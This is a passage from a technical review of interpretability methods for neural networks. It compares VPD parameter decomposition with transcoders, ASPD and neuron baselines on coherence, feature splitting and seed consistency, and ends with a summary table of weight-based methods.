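A decomposition can reproduce a model well even if people can't make sense of its parts. To test whether the parts were coherent, the researchers gave a language model several examples that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way. Transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output scored worse, although they reconstructed that output better than the usual transcoders did.

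VPD's result depends on ignoring causal importances below 0.1, and its scores were much lower when these were included. Ignoring them seems reasonable, since subcomponents with such low importances barely affect the loss. But the test measures only whether the examples that activate a part have something in common, so a part could pass even if no one knows what it writes.

The methods differed most clearly in how they used extra capacity. VPD stayed at 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, but the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary as the researchers increased its size from about 4,000 to 32,000. This suggests that transcoders were splitting broad features into narrower ones.

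To check for splitting directly, Bushnaq and colleagues counted the write directions in the smaller decomposition that had a cosine above 0.5 with more than one write direction in the larger one. They found such multiple matches for 57.0% of per-layer transcoder features but only 2.7% of VPD subcomponents. The VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it appears, because even between VPD runs that differ only in their random seed, the closest match has an average cosine of 0.48, so few subcomponents could have multiple matches above 0.5. The steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence.

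Transcoders trained in the usual way were also more consistent between seeds than VPD, with average cosines of 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders. Training them for the final output instead lowered these to 0.44 and 0.35, slightly below VPD. Much of VPD's inconsistency may therefore come from its training objective, since many different sets of parts can preserve the same output. Consistency doesn't prove that a method is correct, because it can make the same mistake in every run.

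### Larger models and other baselines

When they announced VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Weights Read and Write Features* after testing VPD and their own method, ASPD, on single weight matrices from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B.

ASPD learns features of the residual stream and a rank-one part of the matrix for each feature. A part is used only when its feature is active, so the matrix's output becomes

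$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c,$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if feature $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. Training makes $\hat y$ match the matrix's real output while the same features reconstruct the residual stream. VPD instead has to learn from changes in the model's final output, which may be a weak signal for one matrix in a deep model.

On the Gemma matrix, ASPD scored 0.62 on a similar intruder test, while VPD scored 0.20, which is no better than guessing. VPD's parts were also much more redundant. For two randomly chosen parts, the tokens that activated both made up 44% of those that activated either, compared with 3% for ASPD. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD improved its results, but they were still worse than ASPD's.

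This result is a serious warning about scaling VPD, but the comparison isn't neutral, because Cao and colleagues were testing their own method and VPD is sensitive to its settings. They trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens, whereas the original VPD run used about 13 billion to decompose a whole model. ASPD also drops two of VPD's main requirements, that the parts add up to the original matrix and that they can be removed in any combination, so it has less protection against feature splitting. The paper also shows that a transcoder can be treated as a special case of its approach, so the boundary between decomposing activations and decomposing weights is not sharp.

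Activation-based methods also differ greatly from one another. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests them on an artificial MLP whose output is always a sparse sum of known vectors. Sparse autoencoders could have represented these vectors exactly, but the average cosine between each true vector and its closest match in the autoencoder was only 0.365 to 0.469. Transcoders did better on every measure, even when they selected their active features by a different rule from the MLP's. A transcoder has to learn how the input produces the output, rather than only find a compact code for the output as an autoencoder does.

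For ordinary models, individual neurons may be a stronger baseline than either decomposition. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures whether a replacement layer responds to small changes in its input as the original does. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the original neurons. Nearly all of the transcoders' score came from features that closely resemble neurons. Neither VPD comparison included neurons as a baseline, so we don't know how much either decomposition improves on them.

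### Requirements and results of each method

The table below compares the main methods. For methods that use learned features or parts, the symmetry column describes the result after training, because training can depend on the coordinates.

| Method | Data needed | Basis assumed | Symmetries respected | Largest model in the main experiments | What a result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path products | None | Tokens at both ends | Linear changes of basis | Two-layer attention-only transformer | Exact effect of a path for a given attention pattern |
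| Compact proofs | None | Tokens at both ends | Depends on the bounds used | One-layer transformer | Guaranteed minimum accuracy |
| Vocabulary projection | None, but text to check results | Tokens | Linear changes for matching read or write vectors, otherwise rotations | Llama-3.1 70B | Tokens a component would promote directly |
| SVD of weights | None | Perpendicular directions | Rotations of the stream | Llama-8B | Directions a matrix amplifies most |
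| Weights between features | Activations, plus text to identify interference | Learned features | Linear changes of the stream | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Strength of a direct connection |
| Bilinear layers | None, but activations to label features | Perpendicular eigenvectors | Changes inside the layer, rotations of the stream | 335 million parameters | Exact interactions between pairs of inputs |
| Weight-sparse transformers | A new training run and task examples | The model's own coordinates | Reordering and sign flips | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | A small circuit is enough for a task |
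| Parameter decomposition (VPD) | Billions of tokens | Learned rank-one parts | Linear changes of basis | 67 million parameters, or one matrix of Qwen-3-8B | Parts an input needs under the ablations tested |
| Gradient and curvature methods | Text and gradients | Directions that depend on lengths and angles | Rotations | 7 billion parameters | Broad kinds of processing |
| SVD of fine-tuning changes | None, but conversations for monitoring | Perpendicular directions | Different factors of the same adapter, rotations | 8 billion parameters | Inputs that use what fine-tuning changed |
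| Trained weight readers | Many networks with known answers | Usually the base model's coordinates | Different factors of the same adapter, if corrected for | 32 billion parameters | The weights contain enough information to predict a property |
| Transcoders, for comparison | Activations | Learned features | Linear changes of the stream | 27 billion parameters | Features that can imitate a layer |
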